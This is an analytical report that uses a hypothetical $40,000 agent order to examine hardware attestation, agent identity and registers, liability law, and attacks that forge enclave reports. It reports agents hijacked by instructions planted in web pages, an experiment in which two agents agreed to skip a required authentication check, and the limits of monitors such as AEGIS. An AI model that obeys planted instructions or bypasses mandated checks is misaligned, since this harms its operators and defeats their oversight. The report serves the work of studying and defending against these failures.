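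An agent's tools can also change. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) describes an agent that is certified to write and test code and then acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The agent can now do much more, but its program file hasn't changed, so its measurement stays the same and its credentials remain valid. Zhou would put a hash of the complete tool list into the agent's certificate and compare it with the current list whenever the agent asks for access. Adding a tool would then invalidate the certificate until a person or organisation approved the change. For a tool whose code is secret, the hash covers only its public description, which includes its name, version and inputs, so the tool's owner could change what it does without changing the hash. The supplier's ordering site, which Dana's agent uses, is a tool of this kind.

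### Measuring the GPU

Large models run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which a quote from the main processor does not cover by itself. Nvidia's H100 was the first of its chips with a confidential mode, in which the GPU closes off most of its memory and exchanges encrypted data with a protected virtual machine. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, describe how a verifier inside the virtual machine checks the GPU:

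1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the GPU's attestation key to Nvidia. It substitutes its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, in case a compromised driver supplied a false one, and asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate in the chain has lost its validity.
2. It requests a signed report from the GPU. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings.
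3. It downloads Nvidia's signed lists of approved values for that version of the driver and firmware, and compares them with the records.
4. If everything matches, the user can put the GPU into service.

Nvidia supplies the approved values, so they can't include a customer's model. A good report shows that the GPU is genuine, with current firmware and the right security settings, assuming nobody has forged it. The software in the virtual machine still has to identify the weights.

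The GPU's attestation also doesn't cover the rest of the server. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of enclaves for AI agents, stress that the GPU depends on a protected virtual machine from Intel or AMD. They cite benchmarks in which the GPU's confidential mode reduced throughput by only 4 to 8 percent, so speed is no longer much of an objection. On Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, a verifier checks an Intel TDX quote together with the GPU's report, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The links between the GPUs in a server are encrypted too, which matters for models too large for one chip.

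Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Nvidia has published few detailed specifications, so Gu and colleagues pieced the design together from patents, a presentation, the open-source part of the driver and their own experiments. Nvidia's patents and the presentation differ on which processor on the chip generates the attestation report. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't affect users, but it shows that even specialists can confirm little about the design.

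### An identity made of several companies' parts

An agent in the cloud is usually the work of several companies. One trains the model, another writes the prompts, others run the tools, and a cloud company owns the machines. A launch measurement reduces the contents of a virtual machine to a single hash, so a verifier can't tell from the hash which company supplied which part.

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, built a system called Omega to separate the parts again. When it starts, Omega measures its software and checks the GPU. A user sends a nonce and receives a report from the AMD processor, with a data field that covers the nonce, the hash of the GPU's report and a public key for an encrypted connection. This exchange has to happen only once. For each later task, Omega measures the user's input, the user's policy and the result. It returns these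 measurements with the result, along with the stored measurements of the agent's code, the model, any fine-tuning and the agent's policy.

Reusing the stored measurements saves a lot of time. In the researchers' tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, but attesting the input and output added only about 0.2 seconds. The researchers also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols. If the processor and GPU reports are sound, a user who accepts Omega's final report can trust that the result came from a genuine Omega system with the required components.

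Omega also controls what the agent may do. A policy engine outside the agent checks each tool call before it runs, and a tamper-evident log records the decision. One example in the paper is close to Dana's problem. A user asks the agent to buy a guitar, but the agent has read a planted instruction to always buy guitars in pairs. A rule that allows one purchase per task blocks the second guitar, even if the model follows the planted instruction. A similar rule could refuse any order above $5,000, but only if the engine has access to the price. It could read the price in a structured call to a purchasing tool, but Dana's agent works through a browser, where the same order might look like a series of clicks.

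The engine that enforces an agent's rules needs to be outside the model because a model may not follow a rule it is given. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues with agents whose policy required them to authenticate each other. In one run, the two agents agreed to skip one of the two checks.

Omega is still a research prototype. It lacked the hardware-enforced isolation that should keep agents away from the software supervising them, and the researchers also evaluated it without the measured start-up. They estimated that the isolation would slow an agent by no more than 0.03 percent, but they didn't test whether it would hold.

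The "identity" Omega produces is a set of hashes, not a name. The hashes could show that Dana's agent used a particular company's model, if that company had published the model's hash. Forough and colleagues conclude that several hardware components are mature enough for targeted use, but no established framework yet combines them into a complete system for agents in production.

### Approved code and bad behaviour

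Even a complete set of measurements describes the agent only at the moments when they were taken. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a check just before the model runs, which compares the model, the tools and a hash of the standing prompt with the approved versions. In the simulation, this check ran only once, when a request first entered a group of cooperating organisations, so agents that the request reached later were not checked. The simulation also used plain comparisons inside one program, with no signed reports, so it tested where such a check might go but not whether an outsider could rely on it.

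More frequent checks would catch a swapped model or tool, but not an agent whose software is intact and whose instructions come from an attacker. Kurtz and Krawiecka contrast agents with older software. If a program is fixed and always does the same thing with the same input, you can mostly predict what it will do once you know what code is running. But an agent's next step depends on how a model responds to whatever it has just read, so the same approved program on the same approved machine can order printer paper after reading one web page and $40,000 of equipment after reading another.

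*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a victim a hijacked authorised agent. It has valid credentials, uses permitted tools and opens files that its user may open, so it passes identity and permission checks. An action record might not help either. Otsuka and colleagues observe that an audit trail accurately records whatever an agent does without establishing whether its purpose was legitimate.

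Running the model again may not settle the matter. If the supplier had the exact prompt, it could check whether the model orders $40,000 of goods a second time. But models commonly choose each word partly at random, so the second run may differ for innocent reasons. Sokolov notes that an exact repeat would require the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator when the reply began. Even these might not be enough, because GPUs add long lists of numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding errors. The repeat would also need the same numerical software and hardware set-up. Without all this, a quote can show that a reply came with a certain machine state, but nobody can reproduce the reply from the recorded input.

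Zhou compared the repeatability of nine models from seven providers, in 15,120 comparisons, and found that it varied by a factor of 5.8. For models that are repeatable enough, Zhou turns replay into a statistical test. Suppose a substituted model would give a detectably different answer in a fraction ε of cases. The chance that it passes *n* random checks is (1 − ε)ⁿ. If it does pass all of them, then at significance level α one can conclude that

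ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With α at 0.05 and 100 successful checks, ε is at most about 3 percent. This bound would be useful to a customer who sends thousands of requests and suspects the host of using a cheaper model. It is less useful to the supplier, whose one disputed order might be among the 3 percent.

### Attesting behaviour instead

Some researchers have concluded that systems should attest what an agent does. Li and colleagues built AEGIS, a system for shared scientific supercomputers. It gives each agent a profile of permitted files, network addresses, tools and data volumes. A monitor in the operating system's kernel tracks the files the agent opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes, and produces a signed summary every second. A central verifier compares the summaries with the profile. It also checks for agents that pass data to each other, and can slow, suspend or end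 a job.

The researchers staged four kinds of attack, three times each, and AEGIS detected all twelve. Detection typically took half a second, by which time the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. Six harmless workflows with 42 actions set off no false alarms. These are good results on a small set of tests that the researchers designed themselves. In a separate experiment, when they switched off any one of four specialised checks, exactly one of the four attacks got through, which suggests that AEGIS works best against attacks that somebody has anticipated.

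Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the profile, because an action that the profile should forbid but permits doesn't count as a violation. They also assume that nobody has compromised the kernel or the monitor. A TPM can help establish that the machine started with the approved kernel, so the two methods would complement each other.

AEGIS would probably not have stopped Dana's order. Her agent used a permitted browser to visit a permitted site, and a $40,000 order takes about as many bytes as a $400 one. To catch it, the monitor would have to assess the purchase itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a related open problem, attesting that a verified chain of authority approved each action. Enclaves could provide the computing base, but the survey predicts serious engineering difficulties because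 models need a lot of memory, send out their answers piece by piece and behave unpredictably.

Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest a halfway measure: fixing an agent's tools at the start of a session and including all of them in the enclave's measurement. A relying party would then know exactly which tools the agent had, but not whether they were suitable for the task. Tools that are harmless alone can also be dangerous in combination, for example if one reads confidential files and another sends messages. Kurtz and Krawiecka call this the composition problem, and they present their whole proposal as speculative.

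*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) largely sets aside what the agent is. In its main example, an agent wants to deploy new software. A central hub first requires signed statements from the testing system, the code reviewers and the security scanner. Each statement must refer to that request and expires, so the agent can't reuse an old approval. For Dana's order, the employer's budget system and her manager could supply the statements. They would only have to check whether the company wanted $40,000 of supplies, not which model the agent was using or whether somebody had planted instructions in a web page.

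For a single expensive order, this approach seems more suitable than any measurement of the agent. It also shifts most of the work from the chip to the organisation, which has to decide who may approve what. Hardware evidence would still help with a narrower task, such as showing that the hub was running the approved software when it let the order through.

### What the supplier could establish

Suppose the supplier and Dana's employer had prepared well, so that when the order went out, the laptop responded to a nonce with a TPM quote that included a hash of the order. Suppose also that the cloud company was willing to attest its servers. The table shows what the supplier could then establish about the software and the model, assuming the hardware is sound and the quote really came from Dana's laptop. It doesn't cover whether a court would accept the evidence.

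| Claim about Dana's agent | Status | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop started with approved firmware and an approved operating system | Shown | The registers and event log match the reference values |
| The order on file is the one that went into the quote | Shown | Any change to the order would break the match |
| The laptop launched the approved version of the agent program | Shown under conditions | The operating system must measure programs at launch, and someone must supply a reference hash |
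| The model that Dana's employer paid for made the decision | Shown under conditions | The cloud company must measure the weights, attest the GPU and tie the reply to its report |
| The agent had only the approved tools | Shown under conditions | Measured code must fix the list and block additions |
| A spending check ran before the order | Shown under conditions | The check must be in measured code that the agent cannot bypass |
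| The spending check was any good | Not shown | Jin and colleagues' filter ran every time and missed nearly half of the unsafe content |
| Nobody had taken over the agent program since its launch | Not shown | The measurement dates from the launch |
| The instruction came from Dana and not from a web page | Not shown | The measurements are the same in both cases |
| The model would make the same decision again | Not shown | A repeat needs the full input, the random state and the same numerical set-up |

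## The case for assigning responsibility by law and registration

Dana's supplier may not need any of this evidence to get paid. When her employer opened its purchasing account, it gave a company name and billing address and agreed to the supplier's terms. The supplier can send the $40,000 invoice to that address and sue the company if it won't pay. It can do both whether the agent ran on a laptop with a TPM, a rented server or an old desktop.

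Accountability could rest entirely on records such as accounts, contracts and registers. The law would specify in advance which roles carry responsibility, and the records would identify whoever fills them.

| Role | In Dana's case | Where the name comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, who runs the agent | Dana's employer | The purchasing account |
| Deployer, who runs an AI model for customers | The cloud company | Its contract with the employer |
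| Developer of the agent | Whoever wrote the purchasing program | The software licence |
| Developer of the model | The company that trained it | The cloud company's product terms |

(The EU's AI Act uses "deployer" for the organisation that uses an AI system, which here would be Dana's employer.)

Under liability by role, the supplier doesn't have to reconstruct what happened inside the agent. The employer chose to use the agent, decided which accounts it could reach and could have set a spending limit at any time. The employer also keeps the savings when the agent works well. Having to pay for bad orders gives the employer a reason to prevent them, and if the software is at fault, the employer can try to recover the money from the developer. Attestation might help in that dispute, but the supplier can bill the employer before it is resolved.

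### Orders that nobody approved

Agency law lets one person commit another to a contract. If a company authorizes a purchasing manager to buy, the manager's orders bind the company. Orders that exceed the manager's authority may also bind it if the company's own conduct led the seller to believe the manager had that authority.

The law allows only persons to be agents in this sense, so an AI agent can't be one. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that US courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. The supplier can therefore treat the order as coming from the employer itself.

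However, replacing an employee with an AI agent makes it harder for others to recover their losses. When a human buyer exceeds their authority and the company isn't bound by the contract, the seller can usually claim its losses from the buyer, but it can't collect from a program. Employers are also automatically liable for much of their staff's carelessness at work. A program isn't an employee, so a person harmed by an agent usually has to show that the operator was careless, for example in giving the agent too much access.

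In the United States, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act largely prevents the employer from avoiding the order on the grounds that no human there agreed to it. The section allows two programs, or a program and a human, to form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, published the act in 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, which applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The uniform act's drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left the courts to adapt the act's definition to them.

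Section 14 makes a contract possible, but whose order it was must still be proved. The ordinary law of mistake also still applies, and may be the employer's best defence. A US court can release a party from a mistaken contract if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. A company that has bought $400 of supplies every month for years and suddenly orders $40,000 worth might qualify, particularly if it contacted the supplier within the hour.

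The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Under Air Canada's actual policy, which was on another page of its website, customers could not claim it after travel. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

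The ruling does not bind other courts, and it was about misleading advice rather than an order. Still, Moffatt won without anyone having to establish which model wrote the answer or what machine it ran on. Air Canada was responsible for the chatbot because it was on the airline's website.

### Harm to people outside the contract

Contract law is little help to someone who never dealt with the operator, but older rules on negligence and defective products already cover some of the harm, and legislators have been extending them. Otsuka and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents, and pointed out that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate. Their conclusion is fair only as a description of statutes written specifically for agents.

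California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including that the AI didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, so an operator who took sensible precautions may well win if the failure was very unusual.

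The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make a larger change by treating software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a defect in software injures someone, the manufacturer has to pay even if it wasn't careless, and a company that substantially modifies the software can take on the same liability. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

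Dana's supplier, which shipped $40,000 of unwanted goods, could not claim under the directive and would have to rely on contract. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely for business use, or loss of data they don't use professionally. If an agent on Dana's home computer deleted her family photographs, she might have a claim against the agent's developer.

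In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims, including claims against operators. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. Claims against a careless operator therefore still depend on the laws of 27 countries. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for EU legislation.

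*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe. Experts it cites warn that existing law may not cover agents that go rogue, which would leave nobody to sue. Members of Congress have instead proposed making developers answerable. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

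The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, so its sponsors are still inviting comments. Dana's supplier might be such a third party and have a claim against the company that trained the model. But neither proposal is law, so for now the supplier's claim is against Dana's employer.

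### What a register would add

The supplier could find the employer because the two companies already had an account. An agent that calls strangers has no account with them, and several researchers have proposed identifiers for such cases. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested giving each agent a unique identifier that would link its actions to its user, developer and deployer.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes such a scheme in more detail. Its ID identifies an instance, roughly one chat session, because two sessions with the same model can behave quite differently if an attacker has hijacked one of them. The ID has a part for the system and a part for the instance. The documents attached to it include the system's safety information, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created.

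Suppose somebody sets up an agent to run scam calls, and it creates a dozen more agents on several companies' services. Under the scheme, the telephone company records the ID of each agent that makes a call. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from those agents to the original one, then get the user's name from its deployer, with a warrant if necessary. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably do this already by tracing internet addresses, so the scheme might only save time.

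Their scheme doesn't rely on scammers volunteering IDs for their agents, because governments could require banks to ask for an ID before a large transaction, and a telephone company could ask for one before connecting calls. The researchers recommended starting with limited trials in which agents without IDs could still use most services. They also warned against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, since an attacker's agent might pose as somebody else's and get an innocent user into trouble.

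People who run agents on their own computers have no deployer to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. That would solve the technical problem of issuing IDs, but Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls the website, so a similar service for agents could issue millions of IDs without learning any operator's name.

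A hash of the model wouldn't identify the operator either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes it as a partial identifier, because every agent that uses the same release of a model has the same hash. The paper favours decentralised identifiers, which anyone can generate cryptographically and which are unique without a central register. But somebody still has to connect the identifier to a person or company that a court would recognise.

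Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this step identity binding, which means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare the result to a car's licence plate. Most people who see the plate can't look up the driver, but the police can. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold an operator's name and release it only for legal action. Unlike *The Human Root of Trust*, the paper would let a corporation be the responsible party.

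To sue on the invoice, the supplier needs the defendant's legal name, checked against a company register or a passport, and an address for serving court papers. It can collect on a judgment only if the defendant has money or insurance. A manufacturer certifies a TPM's key before anyone has bought the laptop, so the certificate can't contain any of this information.

Finance already has a register that could help assign responsibility for an agent's actions. The Legal Entity Identifier is a 20-character code that can be used to look up a company's legal name and registered address, and banks use it to identify the parties to a trade. An agent could present its operator's code with each order. The supplier would then know which company to sue, but would need a credit check to find out whether that company could pay damages.

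Officials have begun to ask for agent identities too, mostly for security reasons. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports a speech in which Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence community, said that the government had no unified system for identifying agents across agencies and that his office planned to start testing tools that autumn. He wanted to use identities to decide what an agent may do on government systems, a different purpose from helping outsiders claim compensation. Otsuka and colleagues found that a concept paper on agent identity from NIST, the US standards agency, offered no guidance on implementation. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described it as too early to judge whether identity frameworks for agents would prove practical at scale.

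### Who else could use the identifier

A public list of companies reveals much less private information than a permanent identifier in a person's laptop can. In 1999, Intel gave each Pentium III a serial number that software could read. Privacy groups called for a boycott because websites could have used the number to recognise people wherever they went online, and Intel dropped the feature from its next generation of chips.

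The same worry came up at the November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF 127). *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes working group discussions on delegated access and the identity of running software, and an exploratory session on tracing what agents do. Flanagan, who writes about digital identity, thinks liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent. If an agent overspends or discloses something confidential, people will want to know who was involved and what authority they had given it. Websites have other reasons, such as blocking malicious traffic, and each reason may require different information.

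One discussion in San Francisco concerned the difference between a piece of software and a particular running copy of it, which existing standards have tended to blur. Flanagan adds that a service can confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. Dana's supplier, for example, needs to know that her employer accepts responsibility for orders of up to $5,000, but it doesn't need to know Dana's name. If her employer later wants to discipline someone, it can check its own records.

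Flanagan worries most about identifiers that let different services link what they know about one person. A travel site might learn only that somebody looked at flights, but an agent's instructions could reveal its user's medical condition, budget and plans to travel to a job interview they are hiding from their current employer. If the agent showed the same permanent identifier to an airline, a clinic and a recruiter, the three could combine these details without seeing a name.

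Cryptographers had worked on a similar problem for TPMs. In 2004 Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation, which lets a chip prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. An issuer checks the TPM once and gives it a credential for a secret key *f* that stays in the chip. When a website later asks for proof, the TPM computes a pseudonym

K = B^f

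where *B* is a number derived from the website's name. It then proves, without revealing *f* or the credential, that it holds a valid credential for the key behind *K*. A website that always uses the same *B* gets the same pseudonym from the same chip, so it can block a troublemaker or refuse a second account. Another website has a different *B*, and the two can't tell that their pseudonyms belong to one chip. If a website needs no memory of past visits, it can use a random *B* each time, and then even its own visits can't be linked. If an attacker extracts *f* from a chip and it becomes public, anyone can compute B^f and reject that pseudonym.

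This would limit duplicate accounts at each website without a worldwide identifier. But the design also prevents anyone, including the issuer, from tracing a signature back to its chip, even under a court order. Dana's supplier therefore couldn't use the pseudonym to find out whom to invoice. Cryptographers have built related schemes, called group signatures, in which an appointed authority can identify the signer. These would suit accountability better, but they require trusting that authority.

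Manufacturers have mostly chosen simpler methods. Intel used a variant of direct anonymous attestation for SGX, but closed its attestation service in 2025 and now relies on certificates for individual machines. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for security keys, has manufacturers share one attestation key among at least 100,000 devices, so the attestation identifies a device's model but not its owner. A registry like Drake's can't use such an attestation to count devices.

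Drake answers the privacy objection in version 03 of *Agent Identity Registry* (2026). People deserve pseudonymity because it protects their dignity and lets them speak freely about politics, but Drake argues that these reasons don't apply to machines. In Drake's view, an agent that takes part in public life should be recognisable as the same agent everywhere, so that evidence of misconduct can accumulate against it. Drake did include some privacy protections, such as requiring registrars to delete, within 24 hours, most records of the tokens they issued, and sometimes letting an agent prove its trust tier without giving its identifier.

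The argument is right about the agent but doesn't settle the question for its user. A purchasing program has no political opinions to hide, but the agent's history is largely that of Flanagan's traveller, who has a medical condition and could lose a job. Drake acknowledges this risk in version 05, which requires the registry to encrypt the chips' fingerprints and keep them out of public lookups. That protects the hardware's identity, but websites could still compare the permanent identifiers they have seen.

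Drake's position is easier to defend for a company's agents than for a person's. A supplier could reasonably require a company to use one permanent identifier for all its purchasing, whereas a private person could use a different pseudonym for each service and leave their real name with an intermediary. Chan and colleagues explicitly allow for this, since a court can obtain an operator's identity even if it isn't public.

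### Operators out of reach

Liability by role works well against a company like Dana's employer, which is solvent, local and easy to find. It fails if nobody can trace the operator, and it may fail even when the operator is correctly named. The supplier might win a judgment in Ohio against a foreign operator and recover nothing, because all the operator's money is in a country whose courts won't enforce the judgment. Drake suggests that businesses could prefer registrars in their own country. That would give the supplier a local registrar to complain to, but the operator would still be abroad.

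An operator can also create a company with no assets, register it truthfully and run agents through it until somebody sues. The supplier would still lose $40,000, even though the register entry was accurate.

Under the EU's revised directive, a person injured by a foreign manufacturer's product can claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If no such company can be found, a distributor becomes liable unless it identifies one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. This works for physical goods such as toasters, but an agent that people use directly from a foreign website may have no importer or distributor. If nobody liable can pay, member states may use a compensation fund, but they don't have to set one up.

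Most countries require drivers to have insurance as well as licence plates. In Britain, insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people hurt by uninsured and untraced drivers. A register of agents could likewise require proof of insurance or a deposit, and Chan and colleagues mention insurers among the parties that might take on responsibility for an agent. Insurers would then have their own reasons to find out what software the agent runs and what limits it has, which attestation could help show.

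In ordinary trade, a simpler remedy is to take payment before shipping. Once the money has arrived, the supplier doesn't have to know who is behind an agent, and the payer's bank has normally checked the payer's identity. Prepayment doesn't help the victim of a scam call, who never agreed to deal with the agent and had no chance to set terms.

A register also has to ensure that agents show their own credentials. If an intruder copied an ordinary access key from Dana's employer and used it elsewhere, the supplier would look up the key, find a real company with a checked address and plenty of money, and bill the wrong party. A hardware key guards against such copying only if the chip keeps the key secret.

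## Can the hardware's word be forged?

A chip's evidence about Dana's order is reliable only if the signing key has never left the chip and the report the chip signs is true. If either condition fails, a supplier who uses that evidence to determine what software ran or who controlled it is relying on a forgery. Researchers have extracted signing keys from recent hardware and have also gotten it to sign false reports.

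An attacker who extracts the key from a chip can sign any quote on any computer, and it will appear to come from the original machine. If the attacker instead corrupts the measurements before the chip signs them, the signature still identifies the right machine, but the description of its software is false. Drake's registry uses chips mainly to tell identities apart, so it could withstand many attacks of the second kind. Sokolov's scheme couldn't withstand either kind, because a forged quote with the approved measurements would receive the verdict Attested.

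### Attacks that need physical access

A server's memory sits in modules outside the processor, where anyone who opens the case can reach them, so a processor with enclaves encrypts what it stores there. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) trace the current weakness to a trade-off between the strength of this protection and the amount of memory it covers. Intel's earlier enclaves, on PCs, had stronger memory protection but could cover only 512 MB. To cover a terabyte on servers, Intel adopted a scheme in which the same data stored in the same place always has the same encrypted form. Someone watching the memory traffic can learn secrets from the repetitions.

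Two attacks in the autumn of 2025 did this with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. The first, WireTap, worked on Intel SGX servers with older DDR4 memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the equipment at under $1,000 and the time at under 45 minutes. The WireTap researchers extracted a key for signing quotes and used it to forge one. With the forged quote, they joined a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data confidential, and received a secret meant only for genuine enclaves.

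TEE.fail, a month later, extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory and to Intel TDX. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron. An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Intel's own service rated the machine they attacked as fully up to date, yet they extracted the key that certifies its attestation keys. They could then certify their own keys and use them to sign anything. According to *Physical integrity*, one of their forged quotes contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

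The essay puts the time needed at 15 minutes, while Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts it at three minutes and adds that the attacker must also have compromised the operating system's kernel. The kernel requirement is a serious obstacle for a burglar, but a server's owner can install any kernel they want.

Chuang and colleagues also ran AI workloads without protection while passing Nvidia's attestation for confidential computing. They forged the Intel half of the evidence and presented it with a genuine Nvidia report from another computer, so they didn't have to extract a key from a GPU. A GPU's report is therefore trustworthy only if the evidence about the server around it is too. If the company hosting the model behind Dana's agent did this, it could show her employer a complete set of attestations for an expensive model while running a cheap one.

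The result on AMD's chips was narrower. Chuang and colleagues took a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, but didn't report extracting AMD's attestation key. Still, if an agent keeps the key it signs orders with inside such a machine, an attacker who gets that key can sign orders as the agent.

TEE.fail only observed memory traffic, but a later attack also interferes with it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer with $159 worth of parts that blocks some of the processor's writes, so that old data stays in memory and the processor accepts it as current. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one short visit to install the board. On Intel TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and the processor signed a report with that measurement. TDX's optional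 stronger memory protection stopped some of their other attacks but not this one. They also broke protections on AMD's servers, but report forged attestations only for Intel.

According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), earlier attacks that altered memory worked only on DDR4, and TEE.fail had to slow the memory down to keep up. DDRop runs at full speed, which makes it harder to notice.

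### Attacks by whoever controls the host software

Enclaves on a server should also withstand a hostile hypervisor, the program that creates and runs virtual machines. The cloud company controls the hypervisor, and AMD and Intel sell enclaves largely as protection against the cloud company. An attack that needs only the host's software therefore defeats a protection the chipmakers promised.

In April 2026, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde showed in *FABRICKED* that attestation reports from AMD's chips can be forged. They assume an attacker who controls the hypervisor and the firmware that starts the server but has no physical access to the machine. The attack exploits the chips' internal data routing to keep the security processor from setting up its memory protections properly, and the start-up checks didn't catch this. It also let the researchers read a customer's protected virtual machine, and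 it worked every time.

Researchers told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD's bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), was published on April 14, 2026, and lists fixes for its main server processors dated between November 26 and December 15, 2025. The bulletin says the problem affects "some Zen 5-based products", but it lists fixes for three generations of server chips. That autumn, cloud customers who relied on AMD's attestation reports had no way of knowing that a host could forge them.

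Three related attacks followed. One, *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde), needs control of only the hypervisor. It forged reports on two generations of AMD chips in 1 to 25 milliseconds, again with complete reliability. Another, *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), got into fully attested virtual machines by making the security processor use out-of-date memory. AMD accepted that its promises covered Staleus and issued an advisory.

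The fourth, Mior, became public in November 2026. It needs the hypervisor, the start-up firmware and a plug-in device such as a graphics card. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attack gave access to a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, a malicious virtual machine received a signed report that described a harmless one. The researchers tested only one chip model but think two older generations may also be vulnerable. *Mior* (2026) describes the flaw as another way to corrupt the internal routing that Fabricked attacked, but the fix for Fabricked doesn't stop Mior.

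Skyfall, an attack published the same week, exposes data but forges nothing. According to *SKYFALL*, it lets privileged software recover data from inside AMD processors, including the state of protected virtual machines. In one demonstration, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. StackWarp, which The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* summarised in January 2026, let a hostile host run its own code inside a protected virtual machine. A launch measurement wouldn't reveal this.

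This list doesn't show that Intel's chips are safer. Schlüter and colleagues also planned to examine Intel's equivalent of the routing system, but soon gave up because Intel keeps its checks secret. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that the more than 200 vulnerabilities the two companies disclosed that November included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software.

### TPMs, security keys and phones

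Dana's laptop has no server enclave, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say owners of ordinary laptops and phones don't need to worry about DDRop. But laptop TPMs have other problems.

In 2019, Moghimi, Sunar, Eisenbarth and Heninger published TPM-FAIL. They found that the time Intel's firmware TPM and a separate STMicroelectronics chip took to sign varied slightly with secret numbers used in the signature. By timing many signatures, they recovered a key from Intel's TPM in 4 to 20 minutes and a server's key over a fast network in about five hours. Intel corrected its firmware, and STMicroelectronics produced a new version of its chip.

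In 2023, Jacob, Werling and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin published faulTPM, an attack on the firmware TPMs in two generations of AMD processors. They needed two to three hours with the computer and about $200 of equipment to extract everything the TPM stored. AMD replied that physical attacks typically fall outside what processor security covers, and promised better protection in future products.

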